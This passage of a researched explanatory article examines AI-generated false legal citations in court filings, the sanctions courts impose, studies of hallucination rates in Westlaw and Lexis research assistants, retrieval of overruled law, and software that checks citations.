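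The current safeguards seem to have contained *Varghese*. By June 2026, Shepard's listed 289 decisions citing *Mata*, and KeyCite listed 265. The only other court that had cited *Varghese* was the Fifth Circuit, which used it in *Fletcher* as an example of an invented case.

False quotations are harder to contain. Elrod wrote that AI errors now often appear as false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases. *Fletcher* includes a table of sixteen suspect quotations from a lawyer's brief, each beside its supposed source. One row attributes "Sanctions must not be used as mere fee-shifting devices" to *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx*, a real Supreme Court decision. Elrod calls the quotations suspect in the sentence before the table, but the column headings are only "Citation" and "Quotation". An AI research tool that retrieved the table without that sentence could attribute the quotation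 to the Supreme Court and cite a real case for it. A notice at the top of the opinion would prevent this only if the database also attached the warning to each row.

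## Duties and sanctions for failing to check

Westlaw and Lexis can put a warning on a false citation only after somebody has caught it. Courts want lawyers to catch false citations before filing, so they hold the person who signs a document responsible for what it cites. American and English courts imposed such duties long before chatbots existed, and have mostly relied on those duties to deal with false citations produced by chatbots.

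### What a signature certifies

In US federal civil cases, *Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer, or the party if they have no lawyer, to sign every written motion or other paper. Whoever presents the paper to the court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law" or by a serious argument for changing the law.

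Because the rule requires an inquiry, a lawyer who signs a filing has a duty to check it. Until 1983, courts could discipline a lawyer under the rule only for a wilful violation. Since then, a lawyer who honestly believes in an argument can still break the rule by not looking into it. The committee that drafts the federal rules wrote in 1993 that it wanted to eliminate any "empty-head pure-heart" justification for frivolous arguments. A judge may consider how much time the signer had, or whether they depended on another lawyer. But looking up a reported case takes a few minutes, so neither is much of an excuse when the case doesn't exist.

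Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers often sign court documents without considering what signing means.

### Florida's promise that the cases exist

Rule 11 covers legal arguments and does not mention citations. People who have cited invented cases often rely on the same distinction, saying that their legal arguments were right even though the cases don't exist. The English High Court of Justice collected several examples in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). A former solicitor who had cited 25 non-existent cases told the judge that his points were sound anyway. A taxpayer told a tribunal that other decisions must have reached the same result. A barrister's lawyers compared her invented cases to the wrong label on a tin that contains the right product.

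The Supreme Court of Florida (2026) changed the state's rule on signing court filings in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*. Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a court filing in Florida, with or without a lawyer, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". If that is untrue, the court may reprimand the signer, strike the document, dismiss the case, or order the signer to pay costs and legal fees. The court must hear from the signer before imposing any of these sanctions.

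Several local courts in Florida had required people to disclose whether they had used AI. The Florida Supreme Court replaced those orders with a statewide rule and barred courts from issuing new disclosure orders. The rule applies equally to a case that a chatbot invented and a citation that a lawyer mistyped, so a judge does not have to determine how the error occurred.

Under the rule, signers promise only to the best of their knowledge that there are good grounds for the document, but they promise without qualification that the authorities they cite exist. On a literal reading, a lawyer who searched carefully and still cited a non-existent case has broken the rule. The requirement that authorities be "accurately cited" is vaguer. It must cover the volume and page, and it may cover quotations, but the court did not explain whether it also covers a real case that fails to support the point.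 The rule also does not address whether a cited case must still be good law.

### Candour about unhelpful cases

US lawyers also have a duty of candour, which the American Bar Association (ABA) sets out in Model Rule 3.3 and states adopt in their own versions. Under the model text, reprinted in the Bradford Tax Institute's *Rule 3.3*, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of law to a court or leave one uncorrected. California's version also forbids knowingly misquoting a decision.

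The rule also requires lawyers to disclose some cases that hurt their clients. ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* explains that this applies even when the other side has missed the case. Suppose a lawyer in a Manhattan federal court wants to try 48 asbestos claims together and knows about *Malcolm*. The Second Circuit's decisions bind that court, so if the other side doesn't cite *Malcolm*, the lawyer must, but can then argue that the facts differ. Under the official comment, as published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, lawyers need not give a "disinterested exposition of the law".

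The duty covers only directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction that the lawyer knows about. A lawyer who never runs a citator may not learn that a case has been overruled, and so may not break this rule, although failing to check could still violate Rule 11. The lawyer will find it harder to plead ignorance once the other side has written to say that it can't find a case. A lawyer who then repeats the citation risks breaking both rules.

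### What an English court can do

*Ayinde* dealt with two unrelated cases in which lawyers had put false citations before the court. The judges, Victoria Sharp and Jeremy Johnson, held that anyone who uses AI for legal research has a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. They named the National Archives' free database of judgments, the official *Law Reports* and the databases of reputable publishers. A lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research has the same duty. They also listed what a court can do to a lawyer who fails in it:

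| Power | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Public criticism | Available in any case, but rarely enough alone |
| Costs orders | For wasted costs, the lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, and this cost another party money |
| Striking out the case | Depends on the facts; a judge did this to the former solicitor with 25 invented cases |
| Referral to the lawyer's regulator | Likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer files false citations |
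| Contempt of court | The lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it; up to two years in prison |
| Referral to the police | The lawyer deliberately tried to interfere with justice; the maximum sentence is life |

Courts seldom impose the most severe sanctions. One barrister who deliberately had a fake authority placed before a court went to prison for 12 months and was disbarred in 2008. That case did not involve AI.

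In *Ayinde* itself, a trainee barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five invented cases in a homelessness claim. She denied using AI for legal research. The judges thought she had either included the fakes deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that either would be contempt. They chose not to start proceedings, partly because she was very junior and partly because they wanted her regulator to examine how her chambers had supervised her.

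### Who checks, and what they gain

Several people handle a citation before a judge relies on it. The first is the person who drafts the document, who often has the least reason to check because someone else may sign it. In the second of the English cases, an £89.4 million claim against two banks, the client did the legal research himself, partly with AI tools. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, copied the results into a witness statement without verifying them. The judges called it "extraordinary" that a lawyer had relied on a client's research.

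The lawyer who signs a filing faces the greatest risk from a false citation but also saves the most time by trusting the draft. The law centre that had hired Forey did not usually check barristers' citations, and its staff had never imagined that a barrister would cite cases that didn't exist.

Opponents have a better motive to check citations, because exposing a false one damages the other side. The council's solicitor in Forey's case wrote on 4 February 2025 that five of the cases could not be found. Four weeks later, the law centre sent a reply, which Forey had drafted, dismissing the problem as "cosmetic errors". The council then asked for its wasted costs, and a judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay it £2,000 each. In a California employment case, the lawyers had to pay $5,000 to the other side and $1,000 to the court, according to Proskauer's *Quinteros v. Harbor Distrib., LLC*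 (2026).

Opponents gain less under Rule 11. An opponent must send the other side the motion for sanctions and wait 21 days before filing it. If the other side withdraws the citation in that time, the opponent can't file the motion, and so can't recover expenses under the rule. A judge can act without a motion, but any fine then goes to the court. The drafting committee wanted the rule to deter misconduct and encourage corrections, not to compensate whoever found the error. An opponent can still mention the invented case in a reply brief, which may be worth more than recovering expenses.

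Opponents also check selectively. They have little reason to look up a case cited for a point that both sides accept, and some applications have no opponent. Court staff can check both sides because their pay does not depend on who wins. In the claim against the banks, a judicial assistant checked 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. Many of the others lacked the quoted words or did not support the point. One invented decision was attributed to Dias, the judge reading the papers.

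The judge checks last and risks reversal on appeal. Judges also make smaller mistakes. An appendix to *Ayinde* reports that Castel, the judge in *Mata*, fined each of the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, when he imposed a single $5,000 penalty on all three together.

### Both sides with invented cases

In a Mississippi dispute between lawyer Tom Withers and the city of Aberdeen over unpaid legal fees, lawyers for both parties cited invented cases in their filings. Neither side's lawyers protected the court from the other's mistakes. Judge Sharion Aycock raised the problem with them in December 2025, according to the Mississippi Free Press article *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case*.

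Aycock disqualified all four lawyers on 8 June 2026, as ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reported. Aycock also cancelled the trial and fined each lawyer between $1,000 and $3,500, depending on their part in the failure, according to 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI, Cancels Trial*. Mealey's *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026) reports that the fines totalled $8,000 and that two of the lawyers may not practise in that federal district for two years.

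Each side could have gained by exposing the other's invented cases. But a lawyer who doesn't open the cases in their own brief is unlikely to open those in the opponent's, and one who suspects their own citations may prefer not to raise the subject. The two checks can therefore fail together. If each side independently missed an invented case 20% of the time, both would miss it only 4% of the time. If the same habits caused both failures, both could miss it close to 20% of the time.

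### An invented case in a court's ruling

The opponent did everything right in the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), and the judge still relied on an invented case. A mother had asked for a court order to protect her son from his father. After a four-day hearing, the father's lawyer filed a brief that cited this decision:

*Enrique M. v. Angelina V.* (2005) 15 Cal.App.5th 788

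A real case has that name, but it is from 2004, appears in a different volume, and concerns a father's request to change a custody order. The date alone should have raised suspicion, because California's appellate reports were still in their fourth series in 2010, so a 2005 decision could not be in the fifth. The brief also misread the statute by treating fear of imminent serious injury as essential. The statute lists four separate kinds of abuse, and only one requires that fear.

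The mother's lawyers pointed out both errors, but the trial judge still copied the passage into the ruling and refused the order. The copy replaced "Bethany", the mother's name, with "Mother" and omitted the word "objectively". The rest was identical, including a missing space after a section symbol.

On 28 May 2026, the appeal court reversed the ruling and sent the case to a different judge. The justices held that a judge who relies on a fictional case and a misread statute has not properly exercised discretion, even if sound law might have led to the same result. They did not decide that the mother should have won. The reversal came more than 17 months after the trial judge's tentative ruling.

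An opponent who objects too late may get no remedy. In March 2026, another California appeal court upheld an order about a pet dog although it relied on invented cases. ABA Journal's *Appeals court upholds trial order citing fake cases* reports that the losing side had drafted the order and did not object to the citations until much later. When it did, the opposing lawyer insisted that one of the missing cases was real and blamed "inadequate database searches", in a reply that the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces. The Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026) reports that the court fined a lawyer $5,000 and warned judges to verify authorities before signing orders.

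### Several lawyers on one brief

When several lawyers work on a document, each may assume that another has checked it. Under the notes to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signer's responsibility is "nondelegable", so a signer can't escape it by blaming whoever wrote the draft. A court can also sanction co-counsel or another firm that helped cause the violation, and it must normally hold the signer's own firm jointly responsible.

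The English judges considered who had submitted the material to the court and who had received a warning. They cleared the law centre's paralegal, who had passed every query to Forey or to her supervisor. They referred the supervisor, a solicitor, to his regulator because he had done too little after receiving the council's letters. In the claim against the banks, a barrister had seen the documents but had not mentioned that any citations were false. The judges did not refer him, because he had advised against making the application and had not filed it.

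A warning about one citation should also make lawyers suspicious of the rest. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California federal case that *Ayinde* describes, lawyers at the large firm K&L Gates failed to check research that others had sent them before using it. When the court questioned two citations, the lawyers removed those two and refiled the brief with about six other AI errors still in it.

### What Charlotin counts

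Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps the best-known list of these cases. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually false citations but sometimes other false arguments. An opponent's accusation alone is not enough, although the list includes some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed.

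At the end of May 2026, the database had 1,522 cases from around the world, more than nine times the 160 reported in a French news headline in July 2025.

Most of the people in these cases have no lawyer. In October 2025 Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found 160 US cases in the database that involved self-represented litigants and 114 that involved lawyers. The share was similar among the 50 newest entries in late May 2026, which covered only eleven days. Self-represented litigants accounted for 30 of them. Courts had responded to the two groups differently:

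| Most serious result listed | Self-represented | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine or costs | 3 | 2 |
| Professional discipline or referral | 0 | 4 |
| Filing struck out or disregarded, or limits on future filings | 5 | 0 |
| Warning or criticism only | 14 | 3 |
| Order to explain, or sanctions recommended | 0 | 6 |
| No sanction listed | 8 | 5 |

The sample is small, and some of the lawyers' cases were still open. In *H.C. v. Contreras*, one of the five lawyers' cases without a listed sanction, the consequence was the reversal.

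The database can't show how many false citations people file. If a lawyer withdraws one during Rule 11's 21-day period, no judge has to write about it and it may never become an entry. Entries can also appear long after the mistake. The false citation in *H.C. v. Contreras* dates from 2024, but the database lists the case under the date of the 2026 appeal.

### Whether sanctions deter

Charlotin's total has kept rising despite fines and publicity. That could happen even if sanctions work, because far more people now use AI to write court documents, and judges and opponents have learned to look for invented cases. The share of AI-assisted filings that contain invented cases can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are.

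As a hypothetical example, suppose lawyers and litigants file 10,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 2% contain an invented case, and courts catch a quarter of those. The database gains 50 entries. Two years later, they file 200,000 such documents, 1% contain an invented case, and courts catch half of those. The database gains 1,000 entries, twenty times as many, although each document is half as likely to contain an invented case.

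A fairer test would check every citation in a random sample of filings. Florida's new rule began on 15 June 2026, so researchers could compare filings there from before and after that date. They could then compare the change with that in a state that had no new rule. Otherwise, they might credit the rule with an improvement that came from better AI models.

There is better evidence that sanctions fail to stop some individuals. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case in the database, including one with four in 30 days. Forey had another set of non-existent cases before a county court, where a barrister from a different chambers who was standing in for her pointed them out to the judge. But these examples don't show what most lawyers do after a sanction, and four cases in 30 days may have left little time for the first penalty to have any effect.

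The fines alone may be too small to persuade lawyers to check their citations. Suppose checking a brief costs a lawyer $600 in time, and the lawyer sees a 5% chance of being caught with an invented case if they don't check. A fine would have to exceed $12,000 to make checking worthwhile on its own. The largest fine in the Mississippi case was $3,500. Losing the client, the case or the right to practise would cost much more than that, and the publicity might too.

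Some judges have decided that small penalties are not enough. In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, disqualified three lawyers at the firm Butler Snow from a case over fake AI case citations. The firm had repeatedly warned its staff about AI, and Manasco wrote that the lapse called for "more than a fine and reprimand", according to Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025).

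A penalty can't deter people who don't know they are taking a risk. Pfefferkorn found that many of the lawyers had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. About 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers, where there may be nobody else to check a draft. Pfefferkorn did not compare that figure with small firms' share of all filings, so it doesn't prove that they are more careless. Rule 11's drafting committee faced a similar problem in 1983, when it acknowledged that the rule had not been effective in deterring abuses. It blamed unclear standards and judges' reluctance to impose sanctions, and tried to fix both.

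### Litigants with no licence to lose

Regulators can suspend a lawyer, but they have no power over most self-represented litigants. Courts can still fine them, order them to pay the other side's costs, strike out their documents or dismiss their cases. The California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026) reports that in August an appeal court ordered a married couple to pay their opponent's legal fees for the appeal.

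Orders to pay have less effect on someone who has no money, and in the May sample two of the three payments were only $100, one of them in Canadian dollars. Courts can dismiss the case instead, but a person could then lose a good claim because of a bad citation. A narrower penalty is to control what the person files next. One litigant in the sample may now file only through a lawyer, and another must certify every future document.

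Courts also find it harder to prove that a self-represented litigant knew a case was false. In *Olsen v. Finansiel Stabilitet*, which the High Court of Justice also describes, two people cited an invented appeal decision while resisting a debt of more than €5.8 million. They blamed their "extensive legal network". The judge decided, "somewhat reluctantly", not to pursue them for contempt, because a court was unlikely to be sure they knew the decision was invented. Rule 11 similarly allows judges to consider a person's lack of legal advice.

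Practical help may work better than a penalty for people who made an honest mistake. An English tax tribunal advised litigants to ask an AI tool for specific paragraph numbers and to tell it not to answer if it was unsure. The High Court doubted that the second instruction would materially reduce the risk, and insisted on checking against an authoritative source.

Some litigants don't know where to find court decisions. In a 2023 tax appeal, Mrs Harber relied on nine invented decisions that she said had come from a friend in a solicitor's office. When the tribunal told her that it couldn't find them, she asked how it knew that the tax authority's cases were real. The tribunal explained that the authority had supplied full copies, and that anyone could read the decisions on free public websites, which she had not known about.

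## Legal research assistants that answer from a case-law database

Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata*, got the invented cases he cited from a chatbot that could not search court decisions. In October 2023, four months after the judge fined him, LexisNexis released Lexis+ AI, a chatbot that searches the company's legal database before it answers. Thomson Reuters added a similar assistant, AI-Assisted Research, to Westlaw in November.

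LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters told lawyers that the database eliminated or nearly eliminated hallucinations, the usual word for false statements from a language model. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) collected these claims and tested them.

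### From question to cited answer

The companies publish few technical details, but their assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which usually works like this:

1. Search: software turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for passages in the database with similar numbers. It may also match keywords.
2. Selection: the software keeps the passages that score highest.
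3. Writing: a language model receives the question and those passages, and writes an answer.
4. Citation: the software links statements in the answer to records in the database, either as the model writes or in a second pass.
5. Citator: some products also consult the vendor's citator. Westlaw's assistant, for example, can draw on KeyCite's markers.

These steps cover the five checks unevenly:

| Check | Does the assistant make it? |
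|---|---|
| Existence | Yes, at the search step, for any citation linked to a database record |
| Identity | Yes, at the citation step, if the software copies the name and number from that record |
| Wording | Only if a program compares each quotation with the stored text |
| Support | Not separately; it depends on how well the model reads the passages |
| Standing | Only if the assistant consults a citator, which may not warn about every rule that a case repeats |

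Even the first two checks have gaps, because the model can still write a citation from memory. LexisNexis told users to review any citation that came without a link.

A linked citation can also be irrelevant. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real order by a different judge. The plaintiff's name was William Luther, so the search probably matched "Luther" and "judge".

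### A test with 202 questions

Magesh and colleagues registered their questions publicly in March 2024, before running the test, so that they could not later pick the ones the products got wrong. Of the 202 questions, 80 were general legal research, including practice questions for the bar exam, and 70 depended on a place or date, such as whether a precedent had been overturned. Another 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise. One was a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

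The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's assistant and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product that searches guides written by its own lawyers. They then read each answer and its sources. An answer was accurate if it was correct and cited suitable authority for its main claims. It was incomplete if the product refused to answer or gave correct law without a source. It was a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. Citing a case from the wrong jurisdiction also counted as a hallucination, even if the model had summarised the case faithfully. Another reader scored 48 of the answers independently and agreed with the first score on 85% of them.

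| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's overall hallucination rate only because it so often failed to give a full answer. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4, which answered without a database.

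Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and the researchers noted that a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. Length probably explains only part of the gap in error rates. If Lexis+ AI had written 350-word answers with the same error rate per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained an error, still well below Westlaw's 44%.

The products also failed for different reasons. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, so a better search engine would have helped Lexis more. Errors of reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, as it often found useful passages but misinterpreted them.

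### Real cases that decided something else

*Robers v. United States* concerned how much a person who obtained a loan by fraud must repay. The law gives that person credit for "any part" of the lost property that the lender gets back. Westlaw's assistant gave the researchers an answer that cited *Robers* as the Supreme Court decision establishing that a lender who receives the collateral, such as a house, has got back part of the loan money. The Court had held the opposite, because the property the bank lost was money and the collateral therefore didn't count as part of it.

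*Robers* exists, the name was right, and a text search for "any part" would have found the phrase in the opinion. The citation fails only the check of whether the opinion supports the claim it was cited for.

This kind of mistake is easy to make with judicial opinions because judges describe positions they go on to reject. In *Doo v. Packwood*, the appeal court reversed a trial judge's refusal to enforce a promise not to run a grocery store in a building, but Westlaw's assistant gave the trial judge's view as the result of the case. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the judge recounted that the company behind the online game Second Life had announced it would recognise players' rights in their creations, but the assistant reported that the court had recognised those rights.

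### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, left out Westlaw's assistant because Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access three times. Thomson Reuters then complained that they had tested Ask Practical Law AI on research it wasn't meant for, and that Westlaw's assistant was the right tool, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). The company soon gave them access. LawSites' *In redo of its study, Stanford finds Westlaw's AI hallucinates* (2024) reported that Westlaw's assistant hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI in the redone study.

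Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", and that the study included kinds of questions the company rarely or never saw. Magesh and colleagues agree that they chose hard questions and that their rates don't estimate how often a typical customer meets an error. But hallucinations were only slightly rarer on general legal research questions, which suggests that unusual questions weren't the main cause. Thomson Reuters has kept its test data private, so its figure can't settle the disagreement.

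LexisNexis defended a narrower promise in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024). The company wrote that it promised linked citations free of hallucinations, "not perfection". It meant that the links led to real documents. The researchers replied that a tool could meet that standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question.

Dahn (2024), Westlaw's head of product management, argued in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that people should talk about "errors" and consider how much harm each one does. That is reasonable, since a lawyer who opens *Robers* can correct the answer in minutes. But the lawyer has to open it first, and a real case with a working link gives less reason for suspicion than a case nobody can find.

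### Newer products, fewer public results

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying the 2024 hallucination rates to current products, because LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel Legal that August. Repeating the test on the current products would provide up-to-date rates.

The closest study to a repeat is *VLAIR* (2025), by Vals AI, a company that tests AI products. In July 2025, Vals AI gave 200 questions from law firms to ChatGPT and three smaller legal assistants: Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Other lawyers and librarians then scored all the answers without knowing where they came from.

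The legal assistants scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. The legal assistants scored an average of 6 points higher for the quality of their sources, so a case-law database seems to have improved the citations more than the answers. ChatGPT had better sources on questions that needed the newest information, perhaps because some legal products search only their own collections. All the AI products scored higher than the lawyers overall, although the lawyers wrote shorter answers and lost marks for omissions.

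Vals AI gave partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of answers contained a hallucination. The questions named the jurisdiction to search, which removed one common source of error. Most participants did much worse when a question involved the law of several jurisdictions.

Westlaw and Lexis are missing from these results. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and it reports that vendors that had signed up for an earlier round of legal research testing declined to join this one. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were absent. The best-known error rates for the two largest services are therefore still those of their spring 2024 products.

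### CoCounsel in a criminal appeal

Court records offer some evidence about newer products, but not an error rate. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), Sixth Circuit judges became suspicious of a brief whose file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". Farris's lawyer, Steven Howe, admitted that a staff member had uploaded court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel to produce a first draft. Howe had then worked on the draft for six hours.

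All the authorities the judges questioned existed, but three quotations were fabricated. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. It cited *United States v. Anthony* as a case with no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, when that defendant had conceded doing so. Howe agreed that AI had produced the quotations and that he hadn't verified the draft.

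The citations therefore passed the checks for existence and identity but failed those for wording and support. The court didn't explain in its opinion whether CoCounsel had searched Westlaw's cases for this draft or worked mainly from the uploaded documents, so readers can't tell from it which step went wrong. The court removed Howe from the appeal, refused to pay him for it and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

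A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) also found that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often cited cases that did not support the stated principle. Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that in October 2026 a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author had taken propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### When the search misses the right case

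If the right decision isn't among the selected passages, an assistant should say that it found nothing suitable. Demir tested whether language models do this. American judges often follow a citation with a short summary of the cited case's holding. Demir gave each model a passage with that summary removed, five possible holdings and the option "none". In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the true holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was correct.

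Six chatbot models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of the questions with no right holding. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most cautious of the six. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose a holding in 30% of these questions, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the questions that did have a right holding.

When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a second model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That may be a good trade-off for a lawyer, since an unneeded lookup takes minutes. The questions were multiple-choice, and the chatbot models had little or no time to reason, so a full research product might do better.

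### Overruled law behind a valid citation

In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court held that states could not place an "undue burden" on abortion before a fetus could survive outside the womb. The Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, but in a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI still gave the undue burden standard as current law. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned, and the citation had a favourable Shepard's symbol.

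The symbol was right about *Reynolds*, but the answer relied on a passage in which the *Reynolds* court had described *Casey*.

In another answer, Lexis+ AI described a California rule from *Arturo D.* about searching a car for a driver's identity documents. It cited *People v. Lopez* as support, but *Lopez* was the decision that had overturned *Arturo D.* A citator check on *Lopez* alone would have found nothing wrong.

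A model may retrieve a source that reports an overruling and still state the old law. Ask Practical Law AI also gave the undue burden standard as current law, while citing three articles that discussed its reversal, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

### Why search can favour an overruled case

An opinion's text doesn't change when it is overruled, so it matches a question as closely as it did before. It may match better than the decision that replaced it. For example, someone who asks when the "undue burden" standard applies is using a phrase from *Casey*, which has been overruled, and the search will find many older passages that explain the standard.

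Famous cases have a further advantage because later judges repeat their rules. The sales-tax decision *Quill*, for example, stood for 26 years before a 2018 decision replaced its rule. Suppose a database has 200 passages that state the *Quill* rule and ten that state the current one. If all 210 match a question equally well and the software picks ten at random, there is about a 60% chance that all ten will state the *Quill* rule. The model would then be given passages in which the courts appear to agree on an outdated rule.

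A search engine that ranks frequently cited cases higher makes this worse. *Quill* still has all its citations from before 2018, and each new opinion that mentions its overruling adds another. Some experimental systems also index a case by the words later judges use when they cite it, much as web search engines use the text of links. *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law* (2026) points out that earlier research had not separated the value of those words from the case's popularity.

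### Connecting a citator to the search

The simplest fix is to remove outdated law before it reaches the model. This works well for legislation. In *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a system took the relevant date from each question and searched only the versions of statutes in force on that date. Accuracy dropped substantially without the date filter.

Court decisions have no expiry date. If a developer excluded every case with a red flag, the database would lose all of *Quill*, including its due process ruling that is still good law. It would still contain *Reynolds* and its account of *Casey*.

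The timing of the filter matters too. Magesh and colleagues found several answers in which Westlaw's assistant stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. They suspected that the software added citations after the model had written the answer, and left out any case with a red KeyCite flag. One answer included an exception, without a citation, from a Missouri decision that the state's highest court had overruled on that point. Omitting the citation left the bad law in the answer and removed the flag that would have warned the reader.

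A safer design would give the model each passage with its citator entry, including which point a later court rejected and in what decision. The software could also look up the cases cited inside each passage, which would have caught *Casey* inside *Reynolds*. Neither step would correct the citator's mistakes. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that where no court has clearly announced a change, a system should flag the question for legal interpretation and not decide it silently.

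### Why New Jersey's public defenders search old briefs

The established citators belong to Westlaw and Lexis, so an outside developer can't simply add one. Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues faced this problem when they built a search tool with the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender (*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, 2026).

The office first tried NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. Experienced defenders asked it 100 questions, and 66% of the answers had problems, such as citing falsely or failing to address legal details. The team also considered searching all state and federal case law, but decided this was too unreliable without a way to tell whether each case was still good law. They cited research showing that higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. That figure doesn't include cases that courts overrule years later in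 other disputes, so the full risk is larger.

The tool searches the office's own appeal briefs, which defenders already borrowed from colleagues when they took on an unfamiliar kind of case. Its library holds 2,896 briefs from the past 25 years, as well as internal documents and public directives. The tool shows the matching paragraphs with each document's title and filing date. A language model adds a short summary of the case but doesn't write arguments or citations.

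In trials of the search tool, defenders made 194 searches. Of the paragraphs they rated, they judged 66% relevant. The researchers also built a public test from similar documents. On this test, the best of eight standard search models returned only 37% of the relevant paragraphs in its top five results. Training the models on existing legal datasets made them worse, apparently because the bar exam questions and quoted passages in those datasets are so unlike what defenders type.

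Old briefs can also go out of date. A lawyer who filed one in 2005 may have checked every citation, but courts have had two decades to overrule the cases it cites. The library includes alerts about overturned cases, but a defender may not see the right one unless the search returns it. Without that alert, the main warning is the filing date, which shows how many years of later decisions the defender still has to check.

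## Software that checks citations in court filings

Lawyers and courts can also run software on a finished document, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The simplest tools look up each citation in a database. More elaborate ones use a language model to open the cited opinion and compare it with what the document claims.

This checking is still necessary with better chatbots. In Liu and colleagues' drafting test of eight ChatGPT models, the newest fabricated citations more often than the best of the older ones. The newer models also cited more obscure cases. The GPT-3.5 models mostly cited landmarks, with a median of more than 500 later citations per case, but the median fell as low as 105 for the GPT-4o models. A lawyer might recognise a landmark from memory but would have to search for an obscure case, which free databases are more likely to lack.

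### A free lookup tool

Free Law Project's *Our New Citation Finder* (2015) introduced a web page for looking up one citation at a time in CourtListener, the group's free collection of court opinions. In April 2024 the group added a service that checks all the citations in a long passage at once. *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API* (Lissner, 2024) presented it as a guardrail for people who write legal documents with AI.

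Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* explains how the service works. A program sends it up to 64,000 characters of text, or about 50 pages. Eyecite, the citation finder that the group also uses for its citator, picks out the volume, reporter and page of each case citation and corrects nonstandard abbreviations. The service then searches for those numbers among CourtListener's 18.1 million citations and returns one of five results:

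| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Found | One case matches | 576 U.S. 644, *Obergefell v. Hodges* |
| Not found | The reporter exists, but CourtListener has no case at that reference | 1 U.S. 200 |
| Unknown reporter | The text looks like a citation, but the reporter isn't on the group's list | 33 Umbrella 422 |
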